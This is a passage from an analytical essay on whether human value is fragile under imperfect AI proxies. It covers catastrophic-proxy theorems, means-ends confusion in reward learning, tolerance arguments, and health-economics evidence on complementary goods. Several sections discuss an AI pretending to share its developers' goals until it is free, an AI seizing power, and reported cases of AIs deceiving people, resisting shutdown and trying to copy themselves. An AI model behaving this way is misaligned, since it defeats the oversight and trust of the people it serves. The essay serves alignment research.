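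Compactness doesn't require complements. It is guaranteed when value and cost are both sums, the marginal cost of each attribute never falls below some positive amount, and the ratio of each attribute's marginal value to its marginal cost falls towards zero as the attribute grows.

Without diminishing returns, an incomplete proxy may do no harm. In another of Neth's examples, the budget is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, the true value is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy is *y* alone. Each unit of *y* is worth twice as much as the unit of *x* it replaces, so maximising the proxy also maximises the true value, wherever the floors are set.

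Whether the floor is below zero depends on the attribute. Novelty and experience can't fall below zero, but a life can be so miserable that it is worse than no life. The shifted sum from earlier has floors below zero, since each absent attribute contributes minus two thirds.

Even then, an indifferent agent pushes the value below zero only if making things worse keeps saving resources. A farmer who doesn't care about hens may keep them in cramped cages because space is expensive. But an AI that doesn't care about hens and has no use for eggs would save more by keeping none. The low floor therefore matters most when the agent needs beings that can suffer.

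High floors can also protect a product. In the recommendation example, if no attribute can fall below 2, the two-attribute proxy preserves 88% of the best sum and 29% of the best product. With floors of 0.05, it preserves 71% of the sum but only 0.02% of the product. So an agent can ruin a product without eliminating an attribute.

### When a proxy makes things worse than they are

Neth argues that compactness is a poor explanation of why proxies fail. The theorem is about how low the floors would have to be for optimising the proxy to reduce the total, and the actual floors may be higher. In the happiness and beauty example with both floors at zero, an agent that starts from 2 of each raises the total from 4 to 4.25, but one that starts from 3 of each lowers it from 6 to 4.25.

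Compactness also excludes every value function with a lower limit. If no state can be worth less than some amount, then the set of feasible states worth at least that amount includes every feasible state. That set is not compact, because it extends forever in some directions. Someone who thinks that nothing can be worse than extinction has such a value function, but a proxy could still do great damage by their own standards.

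Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best feasible state has some ignored attribute above its floor. Maximising the proxy then can't produce a best state. *Actual Balance* holds if some ignored attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. In that case, optimising the proxy eventually makes things worse than they are today. For example, a university department that maximises its number of publications might end up with hundreds of trivial papers and be worse off than when it started.

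These conditions are easier to accept because they assume less about the value function. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on how states rank. But for the same reason, they can't show that value is fragile. We can't tell from a ranking whether a future has lost 1% of its value or 99.9%, as the comparison of products with logarithms showed. Neth defines the size of the loss as the true value of the best state minus the true value of the state the proxy ranks highest, but calculating that difference requires more than a ranking.

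Omitting an attribute may do no harm if the robot can't change it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot has to keep the ignored attributes at their present levels, and its proxy correctly values the others given those levels, any gain on the proxy is a true gain. Suppose the recommendation system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 5 each of diversity and well-being. If the robot can't change the last two, it will raise the first two to 5, which is the best possible state under both the sum and the product. Neth points out that people often use proxies because they can't measure everything they care about, and that the attributes they can't measure are hard to hold constant.

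### An agent that wants more of everything

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study what happens when researchers train an agent to be similar to humans in some specified way and then let it optimise the world. They consider the limit as the agent's power grows and probability concentrates on the states its proxy ranks highest. They call a proxy *η-catastrophic* if the expected true value in this limit is at or below η, whatever the starting probabilities and method of optimisation. If the true value ends up at its lowest possible level, the proxy is simply *catastrophic*. Because η can be any level short of the best, the loss from an η-catastrophic proxy might be nearly total or only 1%.

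One of Cross and colleagues' three frameworks covers agents whose proxies leave nothing out. Each proxy rises with every attribute people value, but may trade the attributes off differently than people would. For example, the proxy of an AI that runs a restaurant might rise with both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. The AI could still spend its whole budget on producing as many meals as possible, leaving satisfaction at zero.

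They prove that, when the feasible amounts are bounded, an η-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists if and only if some state on the *Pareto frontier* has a true value of η or less. The Pareto frontier is the set of states in which the agent can't increase one attribute without reducing another. So to find how bad such a proxy can be, we look for the worst state on the frontier.

In the recommendation example, with floors at zero, the worst frontier state under a sum has 10 units of one attribute and none of the others. Calling the attributes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, one proxy that prefers this state to all others is

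a + (b³ + c³ + d³)/1000

It always increases when any attribute increases, but the first traces of *b*, *c* and *d* count for so little that the agent won't give up any *a* for them. The true sum is 10, half of the best. The true product is zero. (The framework assumes that true value always rises with each attribute, which isn't so for the product at zero, but the proxy leads to the same state.)

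In the worst case, giving some weight to every attribute is no safer than leaving out three of the four. The harm still depends on whether the goods add or multiply. The proxy in this worst case is also far more distorted than one with slightly mistaken weights.

An agent that wants more of every attribute can reach the worst feasible state only if that state lies on the frontier. Cross and colleagues show that this requires an unusual set of options, in which some state has more of at least one attribute and less of at least one other than each alternative. No such state exists when the agent can reduce all the attributes to their lowest levels together, because every other state has at least as much of every attribute as that outcome.

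### One wrong state

The other two frameworks don't divide value into attributes. The finite one has a fixed number of possible states, and people and the agent score each state from 0 to 1. The researchers can guarantee only that the agent's scores match the human ones in all but a fraction β of the states.

Suppose that people don't consider any state perfect, so none scores 1, and that the scores aren't all the same. A catastrophic proxy then exists if and only if

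β ≥ 1/N

where N is the number of states. In other words, one mistaken score is enough.

In the example, two trains approach a railway junction where an agent controls two switches. The letter *a* means that a train goes straight, and *b* means that it turns.

| Setting | Human score | Agent's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| aa: both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| ab: only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| ba: only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
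| bb: both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The agent is right about three of the four settings, but it chooses the crash. Twenty switches would give more than a million settings, and an agent could be right about all but one of them and still choose the worst.

This catastrophe doesn't come from complementarity. If we treat the two trains going straight as separate goods, their interaction contrast is 0.9 − 0.7 − 0.4 + 0 = −0.2. They are mild substitutes, because either train can prevent the crash by going straight. The agent would make the same choice even if the human scores were exactly additive.

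Perfect states make catastrophe a little easier to avoid. If people give *m* states a score of 1 and use at least three different scores, a catastrophic proxy exists if and only if β is at least (*m* + 1)/N. The proxy must be wrong about every perfect state and one of the worst, because otherwise a perfect state would be among those it scores highest.

In the continuous framework, a state is a point in a space with any number of dimensions, and the value functions are continuous and run from 0 to 1. An agent passes the test if, for states sampled from a smooth distribution, its score differs from the human score by more than α with probability less than β. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy can pass this test however small α and β are. They build one by taking a nearly accurate copy of the human scores and adding a spike at a state people consider worst. The spike reaches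 1 but is so narrow that samples hardly ever land on it.

A bound on the proxy's error in every state would prevent this. If the error is never more than ε, the state the proxy ranks highest has a true value within 2ε of the best, because the proxy can overrate that state by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε. This holds whether value is a sum or a product. In an informal summary, *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, Cross grants that conditions of this sort filter out the worst proxies, but argues that nobody could feasibly ensure them, because a change in one tiny region can break them.

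### Would training produce such a proxy?

Proving that a ruinous proxy can pass a test doesn't show how often training would produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the spike isn't a particularly natural function. Assuming that training favours simple functions isn't enough to estimate the probability, because simplicity depends on the programming language used to describe a function. Cross reports that the choice of language can make the probability of catastrophe arbitrarily large or small.

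Agreement on typical states is still weak evidence of safety, because optimisation doesn't pick states at random. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) describes how an agent that maximises a score estimated from fixed data tends to choose an option that the estimate overrates. A rare error therefore matters more than its frequency suggests if the agent can find it and act on it. The effect depends on the measure, the environment and the choices available, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes, so a proxy isn't necessarily dangerous.

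Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe how ordinary training could plausibly lead an assistant to mistake a means for an end. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant that can't tell which is true may reward eating vegetables for its own sake, even if she only eats them for her health.

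Their example has three states: an ordinary state with a reward of 0, a stepping stone with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward. From the stepping stone the agent can go straight to the goal, but it then returns to the ordinary state and usually has to wait a long time before reaching the stepping stone again. If the goal is worth 100 and the chance of leaving the ordinary state is 1% per step, the best policy earns an average of about 0.97 per step.

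Now suppose the proxy is right about everything except the stepping stone, which it scores at 5. Under the proxy, going round the cycle earns about 1.03 per step, while staying on the stepping stone earns 5. The agent therefore stays there for ever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible. The same thing happens for any fixed degree of confusion between means and ends, however slight, if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit.

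This proxy leaves nothing out, and the true value is just an average over time. A known source of the mistake is a standard method of learning rewards, which assumes that people comparing two short clips of behaviour judge only the rewards within each clip. If they also count what they expect to happen next, and each clip shows a single step, the method learns each state's long-run prospects instead of its reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way in their example gets stuck on the stepping stone.

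Something similar has happened in practice. In a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent was trained to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge using a learned reward. It climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The outcome was harmless, but it came from ordinary training rather than a spike that somebody designed.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the same three researchers try to show that a safe proxy is hard to obtain, which is a stronger claim than that an unsafe one exists. They consider an agent that knows its environment and maximises a proxy for outcomes. For it to do better on average than some safety threshold, the proxy must contain at least this much information about the true values:

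bits ≥ D/p

Here *p* is the highest average chance, over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one specified outcome. D measures how far the threshold exceeds the value expected from maximising an arbitrary goal, allowing for how much that value varies.

If the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary goal achieves about 0.01, including the allowance, D is about 2.3 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the proxy then needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, less than many photo files. If *p* is one in a trillion, it needs about 290 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be far larger. They think identifying even one safe outcome could take terabytes, and that a proxy would need to cover millions or billions of outcomes in case most turn out to be unattainable.

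They also find that a weaker agent can do well with a poor proxy. Under a mild condition, no matter how little information a proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy optimised to a limited degree does better than acting without any information. The recommendation system likewise reached its highest total partway through optimisation, before the robot depleted diversity and well-being.

The information bound assumes that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent, so an agent that learns one future is good learns nothing about any other. A second version allows similar outcomes to share a value, but still assumes that each group of outcomes is independent of the others. If value depends on attributes, this assumption is false whether the attributes add or multiply. Someone who learns that a future is worthless because nobody experiences it also learns something about every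 other future without experience.

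## Do arguments for tolerance assume that goods are separate?

A *tolerance argument* concludes that a future shaped by slightly wrong values would still be worth most of what it could have been. Most of these arguments don't need to assume that value is a sum, so evidence that goods are complements does not by itself count against them. The best-known ones come from Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, and all of hers are consistent with value being a product.

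### Faces with noses

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that Yudkowsky's examples set a component of value to zero. She finds "fragile" an odd word for this, because the effect of removing a component entirely implies little about the effect of smaller errors. Human faces would be fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face.

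Systems that learn from photographs don't leave out the nose. Grace looked at computer-generated portraits on a website and found almost none that were blatantly abnormal, although she had once seen a face made of neon green goo. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, and a person writing down human values might forget boredom. She guesses that in 2009 writing values down seemed closer to how AI would be given them, and that people kept the conclusion that value is fragile after AI had moved on to learning from examples.

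Grace's argument doesn't require value to be a sum. Losing the nose spoils a face, so the parts in her example are close to necessary conditions. Her first premise, that training tends to produce small errors rather than omissions, is a claim about machine learning, not about how goods combine. She also has to assume that small errors reduce value only slightly. That does depend on how goods combine, but a sum is only one of the rules that would make it true.

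### Dividing resources slightly wrongly

Suppose a civilisation divides a fixed stock of resources among several attributes, and the level of each attribute equals its share. Let value be a weighted geometric mean,

V = x₁^a₁ × x₂^a₂ × … × xₙ^aₙ

where the exponents are positive, add up to 1 and represent how much each attribute matters. The best division gives each attribute a share equal to its exponent. If an AI instead maximises a proxy of the same form with exponents b₁ to bₙ, attribute *i* gets the share bᵢ. Dividing the value of the AI's future by that of the best one gives

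fraction kept = exp(−Σ aᵢ ln(aᵢ/bᵢ))

The sum inside the brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another.

The table applies this to five equally important attributes, so the ideal share of each is 0.2. It also shows what other rules imply for the same divisions.

| How value combines | Shares of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 | One attribute gets 0.1%, the rest share equally | One attribute gets nothing |
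| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal-weight sum | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sum of square roots | 99% | 91% | 89% |
| Complements with an elasticity of 2 | 97% | 82% | 80% |
| Geometric mean | 94% | 41% | 0% |
| Plain product | 75% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Minimum | 50% | 0.5% | 0% |

In the first column, the AI gives one attribute three times as much as another that matters equally, yet the geometric mean loses only 6%. So an attribute can be strictly necessary even though quite large errors in its weight do little harm. The equal-weight sum loses nothing in any column because a unit of resources is worth the same wherever it goes. The sum of square roots is more realistic because each attribute has diminishing returns.

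Small errors cost so little under the geometric mean because, near the best division, moving a little from one attribute to another gains almost as much as it loses. The fraction lost is roughly

½ Σ (bᵢ − aᵢ)²/aᵢ

so halving the errors cuts the loss to about a quarter. With shares of 0.25 and 0.15 in place of 0.3 and 0.1, it falls from 5.6% to 1.3%. The minimum doesn't have this protection, since taking anything from the scarcest attribute lowers the value at once. Halving the errors there only halves the loss, from 50% to 25%.

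The plain product is harsher because it is the fifth power of the geometric mean, and the power rises with the number of attributes. Suppose there are 100 equally important attributes, and half get 10% too much while the other half get 10% too little. The geometric mean keeps 99.5% and the plain product 61%. If the errors are 50% instead, the geometric mean keeps 87%, but the product keeps less than a millionth. Yudkowsky's remark that value "falls off rapidly" as one mutates its specification could be true under a rule like this.

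But if levels grow in proportion to resources, the same rule implies that doubling a civilisation's resources multiplies its value by 2¹⁰⁰. A civilisation that got everything right but had half as many galaxies would have less than 10⁻³⁰ of the value. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to prefer exponents that add up to 1 or less, which make small errors much less harmful.

### Ninety per cent of what?

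People often infer that an AI with mostly right values would achieve most of the possible value. MIRI replied by comparing such values to a phone number with nine correct digits out of ten. But "90% right" could mean that the AI cares about nine of ten equally important attributes and ignores the last, or that it cares about all ten but gives half of them 10% too much weight and half 10% too little. If value is the geometric mean of the attributes, the AI would achieve none of the possible value in the first case and 99.5% in the second.

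Giving the AI 90% credit for nine attributes out of ten requires an assumption about how the attributes combine. The earlier proof about omissions showed that a sum without negative terms is enough. Separability alone is too weak, because a product of positive amounts is also separable, yet it loses nearly 99% of its value when one of five attributes gets a 0.1% share.

Complements don't always rule out proportional credit, however. If *n* attributes matter equally, their elasticity of substitution σ is above 1, and the AI divides all the resources equally among *m* of them, the fraction kept is

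(m/n)^(1/(σ − 1))

With an elasticity of 2, the AI gets exactly 90% of the value from nine of the ten attributes, even though each attribute is worth more when the others are present. With an elasticity of 1.5 it gets 81%, and with 1.1 it gets 35%. The fraction falls to zero as the elasticity approaches 1. So the inference from a partial list fails only if the attributes are strong complements.

### When a concept is slightly off

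Grace says she doesn't know how to describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic. She wonders whether people have in mind an AI that values satisfaction a little more than it should relative to joy, or one with a slightly different concept of justice.

The share formula shows that the error about satisfaction and joy would probably be harmless. The error about justice could be worse, since the AI might give justice the right share of resources but spend it on something that isn't justice.

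Suppose an AI gives experience its proper 20% share, but only a fraction *f* of what it counts as experience is felt by anyone. With five equal attributes, the geometric mean keeps f^0.2 of the best value, which is 87% if half the experience is real, 40% if a hundredth is, and nothing if none is. An equal-weight sum keeps at least 80% in every case. If imitation experience takes fewer resources to make than real experience, a powerful optimiser has a reason to push *f* down, much as it pushes down attributes that its proxy ignores. A small mistake in defining an attribute can therefore have the same effect as leaving it out.

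A sum gives limited protection against mistakes of this kind. If imitations replace every attribute, the total is zero even though value is additive.

Yudkowsky now seems more worried about such mistakes than about omissions. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, quotes him explaining why the 2025 book puts little emphasis on fragility. Yudkowsky thinks current technology isn't good enough to produce "that kind of close miss", such as an AI that cares about love, consciousness and novelty but not about music and freedom. He expects developers to get some terms roughly right in training situations, but he expects the AI's favourite outcomes elsewhere to be nothing like what they hoped for.

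A toy model in *On the fragility of values* also shows how much depends on where the error occurs. The true value U is the minimum of a hundred components, including friendship, love and autonomy. If the programmers forget autonomy and the AI maximises the minimum of the other 99, U will probably be zero. But if they specify U completely and then add an error that lies between 0 and 1 in every possible world, the AI can lose at most one unit of U, which is little if U runs into the hundreds. This is a tolerance argument about a rule that is far from additive. Like the earlier bound on a proxy's error, it works because the error is small even in the strange worlds that an optimiser might find.

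A commenter objected that the function without autonomy still seems quite close to U compared with the goals of a paperclip maximiser. The function leaves 99 of U's hundred components unchanged. But it can give a high score to a world that U scores at zero, so whether the two functions are close depends on how we measure closeness.

### Other people's values

Grace also argues that people's values would probably still differ after as much reflection as they like, so "human values" covers a region of possible values instead of a single point. Even one person might reach different values depending on arbitrary details of how they reflected. If an AI's values fall within this region, the future it chooses is no worse in expectation than one chosen by other people.

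This argument doesn't depend on how goods combine, because it only compares one future with another. If other people ignored something you consider essential, their future might be worth nothing to you, and an AI with values like theirs would do no worse. Grace acknowledges that the loss could still be huge for someone who would otherwise have controlled part of the future and used it far better by their own lights.

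In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks why, if extreme optimisation makes slightly different values lead to very different places, this should apply to AIs and not to people. Classical utilitarians might split into factions with slightly different conceptions of perfect pleasure, each finding the others' futures worthless. Taken far enough, this reasoning would lead you to trust nobody with the future except your present self. Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, and he thinks many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. But avoiding the conclusion requires a further claim, such as that people's values would converge on reflection, and he says that nobody has yet defended that claim.

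Under the geometric mean, some human differences seem to matter much more than others. Suppose one person gives five goods equal weight and another gives them weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The first would get 94% of the best possible value from the second's ideal future, and the second would get 95% from the first's. Carlsmith's friends who are happy with endless repetition or experience machines differ from Yudkowsky in another way, because they can do without a good that he considers essential.

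Under the geometric mean, such a difference can be ruinous for one side and mild for the other. If you care about five goods equally and an AI cares equally about only four of them, its ideal future is worth nothing to you. But your ideal future gives those four goods 80% of the resources, so the AI keeps 80% of the value it could have achieved. Carlsmith has defined value fragility as the claim that, if two agents have slightly different values on reflection, a future optimised intensely for one will by default be quite low in value for the other. He notes that this holds in both directions if being "slightly different" does, but in this example it holds in only one.

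This could affect how much an AI would gain by seizing power. Carlsmith suggests that an AI would be more tempted to seize power if it considered a future run by humans worthless. An AI that merely lacked one of our goods would have less reason to take the risk, although we could lose everything if it succeeded.

### Can a machine learn what counts as close?

Discussing an earlier version of Grace's arguments, the alignment researcher John Wentworth said that they skipped a step, because "distance" has no fixed meaning. Two outcomes that seem similar to us may be far apart in an AI's internal representation, or the reverse. He thought human value may well be robust to errors that seem small to people, but certainly not to errors that are small under many mathematically simple measures of distance. He also thought nobody knew how to write down the measure that people use.

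Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that machines can learn the right measure. He argued that simple rules for vision or speech recognition would also be fragile, yet machine learning handles those tasks well. Wentworth answered that predicting images well is different from judging their similarity as people do, and that nobody could check whether a system had learned the right measure. He compared relying on past success to building the world's largest bridge by scaling up a standard design without simulating it first. Shah said his claim was a prediction, not a guarantee. They agreed that a vision model trained on richer data would probably learn roughly the human concept of a tree, but Wentworth didn't expect the same for values.

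Neither argument had to assume that goods are separate. A learned measure of similarity could rate a future without experience as very unlike one with it, as someone who believes experience is a necessary condition for value would want.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues tested the part of the dispute that concerns images in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024). They showed people and vision models three images and asked which was the odd one out. When the images came from broadly different categories, the models matched the majority human answer in 36% to 57% of cases, compared with 33% for guessing. One model placed lizards near plants and fruits that resembled them in texture, colour or background. But when the test was about the boundaries of familiar categories, the models scored between 70% and 94%.

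The researchers then trained one model to imitate human judgments, used it to label a large new set of images, and trained the other models on those labels. The scores on broad categories rose to between 66% and 69%, above the 62% rate at which the human participants agreed with one another. This is possible because the target was the majority answer. Two of Google's general-purpose models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better vision models had before this extra training.

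So Wentworth was right that a model can be good with images and still judge similarity quite differently from people, and Shah was right that it can learn to do better. Before the extra training, the models were good at telling familiar categories apart but weak on broad relations, such as what lizards have in common with other animals. These results come from models several generations old and cover only how they perceive ordinary photographs, so they don't show what a model would pursue.

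Wentworth also sketched how one might calculate which errors matter, by measuring how sharply value curves downwards as the best possible world changes in each direction. If *d* is the size of a change and *h* the curvature in that direction, the loss is about ½hd². A small change in a sharply curved direction can therefore lose more value than a large change in a nearly flat one. An imperfect AI does little damage if its constraints allow changes only in the flat directions.

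The approximate loss for the geometric mean has this form, with a curvature of 1/aᵢ for each attribute, so it is most sensitive to errors in minor attributes. Misjudging a share by one percentage point causes 25 times as much loss if the ideal share is 2% as it does if it is 50%.

Wentworth said the sketch had a very long list of problems, and an important one here is that the approximation fails for omissions. It predicts a loss of 12.5% when one of five equal attributes is omitted, but the true loss under the geometric mean is 100%. We therefore can't work out how much value an omission would lose by measuring small errors, however carefully we do it.

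### How hard the AI optimises

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thought that both sides had left out how an AI's goals shape the future. He described fragility as how much the value of the outcome changes when one changes the goals of whoever is steering the future. This depends on how the goals are changed and on everything else in the situation. A single AI that maximises a flawed goal may do far more damage than a *quantilizer* with the same goal, which picks at random among the better options. Two people who agree entirely about what is valuable can disagree about fragility because one imagines a sudden takeover and the other imagines many AIs that people keep correcting.

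Wentworth preferred to leave the process out as far as possible, so that one answer about human values could apply to many scenarios. This separation helps when we ask how goods combine, because a rule like the geometric mean gives the value of each outcome, and the process determines which outcome we get.

For example, suppose an AI controls half the resources and ignores one of five equal attributes, while people divide the other half evenly among all five. The ignored attribute then gets 10% of the total and the others get 22.5% each. The geometric mean is 96% of its best value, and the plain product is 80%. If the AI controls 99% of the resources, these figures fall to 48% and 2.4%. These calculations assume that a good in one place can complement a good in another. If all five have to occur in the same life, the geometric mean falls to 50% of its best value in the first case and 1% in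 the second, the same as the share of resources that people control.

Correction can also make a process reliable when every part is essential. A commenter on *On the fragility of values* gives the example of a twelve-digit phone number. If you memorise the whole number before writing it down, you will probably make a mistake. Writing down each digit as you hear it is safer, and having someone who can point out your errors is safer still. One wrong digit makes the number useless, as MIRI's comparison implies, but people usually get phone numbers right.

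The objection that an AI looks for extremes applies more directly to Grace's faces. A face generator produces typical faces. When someone set all of one generator's random inputs to zero, which gives roughly its most typical image, they got a normal face. But if you search for the image that most strongly activates part of a vision network, you can get noise and nonsensical patterns. Critics of the analogy argued that an AI planning the future would be more like the search, because it would look for the highest-scoring future rather than a typical one.

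Defenders answered that an AI could plan as some image generators work, by producing plausible plans and favouring those that a learned evaluator rates highly. The critics replied that this sacrifices quality to keep plans typical, and that most good futures would look strange to us now. Whoever is right, a sum is no safer than a product here, as the example of the two trains showed.

Carlsmith thinks that some degree of extremity in how values are pursued is important to the argument for fragility. The paperclip example obscures this because paperclips are very different from what people value, so even a half-hearted pursuit of them produces very little of value to people. Average and total utilitarianism are much closer to each other, and moderate pursuit of either would often recommend the same things. Their recommendations diverge when the search for the best outcome is more thorough.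 Some differences in values don't matter even then. For example, an AI that makes as many paperclips as possible will fully satisfy someone who only wants there to be at least one.

Carlsmith then makes his own tolerance argument. He grants that an AI with slightly wrong long-term goals will produce a roughly worthless result if it optimises for them extremely hard. But he thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, which tolerates more error. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and then chooses on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest action possible. This is more like recognising a picture of a cat than creating the most catlike picture possible, and a slightly wrong concept of a cat is often good enough for recognising one.

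This argument doesn't assume that goods are separate either, because the AI only needs to avoid a certain kind of behaviour. It doesn't need a proxy for the value of the whole future, and people can go on deciding which goods they want. The weak points Carlsmith acknowledges are also about behaviour. The AI might find a way to seize power that its rules don't cover, or it might give the rules too little weight when breaking them would achieve a great deal.

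### Small errors or missing parts?

Whether training produces small errors, as Grace assumed, is now partly a question about how AI systems behave. She expected an AI's values to get closer to human values with more data, and saw no obvious reason why machines should learn values less accurately than people do. But she made an exception for an AI that understands its situation and pretends to share its developers' goals until it is free to pursue its own. Its real goals could be almost anything, so more training data wouldn't necessarily bring them closer to ours.

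In November 2025, Carlsmith found some support for the optimistic view. Fairly basic training had produced AIs whose good behaviour carried over reasonably well to new situations. AIs had also deceived people, resisted shutdown and tried to copy themselves elsewhere, but he thought they mostly did so for recognisable reasons, such as finishing a task, being helpful or preventing harm. He hadn't yet seen an especially worrying case of an AI turning against people to pursue a really alien goal, though he warned that this could change fast. He thinks that people who learn from the bad incidents should also learn from the many cases where nothing went wrong.

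To Carlsmith, much of the misbehaviour looks like a mistake about how much weight to give different values. An AI that deceives somebody to finish its task may care about honesty, but too little. It may also not care about honesty at all, and behave honestly the rest of the time because honesty is useful. Carlsmith considers it quite plausible that the motives behind the good behaviour are strange, and he found some of the AIs' reasoning in tests of deception creepy.

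Good behaviour in ordinary situations is therefore weak evidence about which kind of error an AI has. In the example with five attributes, an AI that gives one of them a weight of 0.1% and an AI that gives it no weight might act alike in almost every test. But if either AI came to control all the resources, the value measured by the geometric mean would be 41% of the best possible under the first and zero under the second.

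## What choice experiments show about complements and substitutes

Researchers have studied how people choose between combinations of health, money and years of life, though nobody can observe how people choose between whole futures. Much of this work comes from health economists, who score different states of health to compare treatments. They therefore need a rule for scoring combinations of health problems, such as poor eyesight and a painful back.

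### Eight kinds of health

The Health Utilities Index, developed at McMaster University in Canada, scores health on a scale where death is 0 and perfect health is 1. Version 2 has seven attributes. Version 3 has eight: vision, hearing, speech, walking, use of the hands, emotion, cognition and pain. Each of these attributes has five or six levels, which makes 972,000 possible states of health. *Multiattribute and single-attribute utility functions for the health utilities index mark 3* (2002) gave the original formula for Version 3. Both versions use the multiplicative form of Keeney's equation.

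The scores for version 3 came from 504 residents of Hamilton, Ontario, according to *What were they thinking when providing preference measurements for generic health states?* (Feeny, Furlong and Torrance, 2018). The residents rated health states on a "feeling thermometer". For some of these states, they then chose between living in that state for the rest of their lives and taking a gamble between perfect health and the worst option, which was either death or every attribute at its worst. Interviewers told them to assume that their income, friends and family would stay the same.

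Noto, Shiroiwa and colleagues (2020), in *Development of a multiplicative, multi-attribute utility function and eight single-attribute utility functions*, repeated the exercise with 1,037 people in five Japanese cities. They fitted the equation to losses. If L is the loss of utility compared with perfect health, and Lᵢ is the loss on attribute *i* on its own scale from 0 to 1, then

1 + c·L = (1 + c·c₁L₁) × (1 + c·c₂L₂) × … × (1 + c·c₈L₈)

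Here cᵢ is the loss when attribute *i* alone is at its worst, and L is 1 when all eight are at their worst. Researchers prefer this version because people find it easier to imagine one attribute at its worst and the rest at their best than the reverse, according to *Development of the Incontinence Utility Index*.

The eight single losses range from 0.46 for hearing to 0.63 for cognition and add up to 4.50. If health were additive, they would add up to 1. The interaction constant *c* is −0.998.

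A negative constant usually indicates substitutes, and here the *losses* are substitutes. Going blind takes less from someone in severe pain than from someone who is otherwise healthy. But that means sight is worth more to a person without pain, so sight and freedom from pain are complements. Whenever one switches from gains to losses, the interaction contrast keeps its size and changes its sign. Written in gains, the constant is

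K = −c/(1 + c)

which is positive and runs to several hundred.

In the Japanese formula, blindness alone leaves a utility of 0.42 and the worst level of pain alone leaves 0.47. Together they leave about 0.20, so the contrast is 1 − 0.42 − 0.47 + 0.20, or 0.31. If the two losses added, the utility would be −0.11, which is worse than death.

These numbers also rule out the kind of sum discussed earlier, in which no contribution is negative and at most one loss can remove more than half the value, because seven of the eight losses do so here. That proof doesn't apply to the shifted sum, but the shifted sum would give a person with all eight attributes at their worst a value of about −3.5. The Japanese formula gives that person −0.002, almost exactly the value of death.

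So health attributes look like strong complements, but none of them is necessary for a life worth living. When any one attribute is at its worst, between 37% and 54% of the value of perfect health remains, and about 7% remains when vision, speech and cognition are all at their worst.

### How far to trust the formula

Noto and colleagues did not measure the interaction for each pair. They calculated *c* from the eight single losses and the total loss, so it shows only that the single losses add up to much more than the loss of everything. With that value of *c*, Keeney's equation makes every pair complements. As a check, a separate group of 263 people scored 53 states of health directly, and their scores agreed fairly well with the formula (a correlation of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement).

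Part of the pattern may arise because people attend to only a few attributes. When Feeny and colleagues asked the Canadians which attributes had mattered most in their decisions, half named two of the eight and another 21% named three. Someone who looks mainly at the two worst problems on a card will hardly lower the score for six more. The losses will then look like substitutes, and the goods like complements, even if that person would have counted every problem separately after thinking longer.

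Dislike of risk is a less likely explanation. To turn thermometer ratings into gamble scores, Noto and colleagues raised them to a power of about 0.75 for some respondents and 0.84 for others. This adjustment makes the scores higher and each single loss smaller. Without it, the single losses would add up to more than 4.50.

People disagree about where zero belongs. Of the 774 Japanese respondents whose answers went into the formula, 226 rated the all-worst state no better than death, and the rest rated it better. The original Canadian formula puts the all-worst state at −0.36. Moving the zero changes what share of the value a loss takes away, but not whether two attributes are complements.

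The EQ-5D, a shorter questionnaire covering mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety, often has an additive scoring rule. The standard British rule from the 1990s is additive except that it subtracts 0.081 for having any problem and another 0.269 if any attribute is at its worst level. Extreme pain alone leaves a score of 0.264, extreme anxiety alone leaves 0.414, and the two together leave 0.028. The contrast is 0.35, close to the Japanese figure for blindness and pain. This rule resembles the gate described earlier, except that falling below the threshold removes about a third of the value instead of all of it.

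### Coin tosses over money and years of life

Some people who take the all-or-nothing test would rather be sure of getting one good than toss a coin for both or neither. Economists call this preference *correlation aversion*. If someone with this preference maximises expected utility, the interaction contrast is negative, so the goods are substitutes on the utility scale inferred from choices between gambles.

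In *Measuring Multivariate Risk Preferences in the Health Domain*, Attema, l'Haridon and van de Kuilen (2019) gave tests of this kind to 98 people at Erasmus University Rotterdam, who took part for course credits. Everyone imagined having €240,000 and 40 more years to live. One question asked them to choose between two coin tosses. The first gave either €44,000 more or seven more years of life, and the second gave either both or neither. Other questions used losses, or applied both changes to the same good. All the outcomes were hypothetical.

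The table shows how often people chose to put one change on each side of the coin, averaged over three questions of each type.

| The two changes | Gains | Losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both in money | 81% | 48% |
| Both in years of life | 88% | 47% |
| One in each | 77% | 32% |

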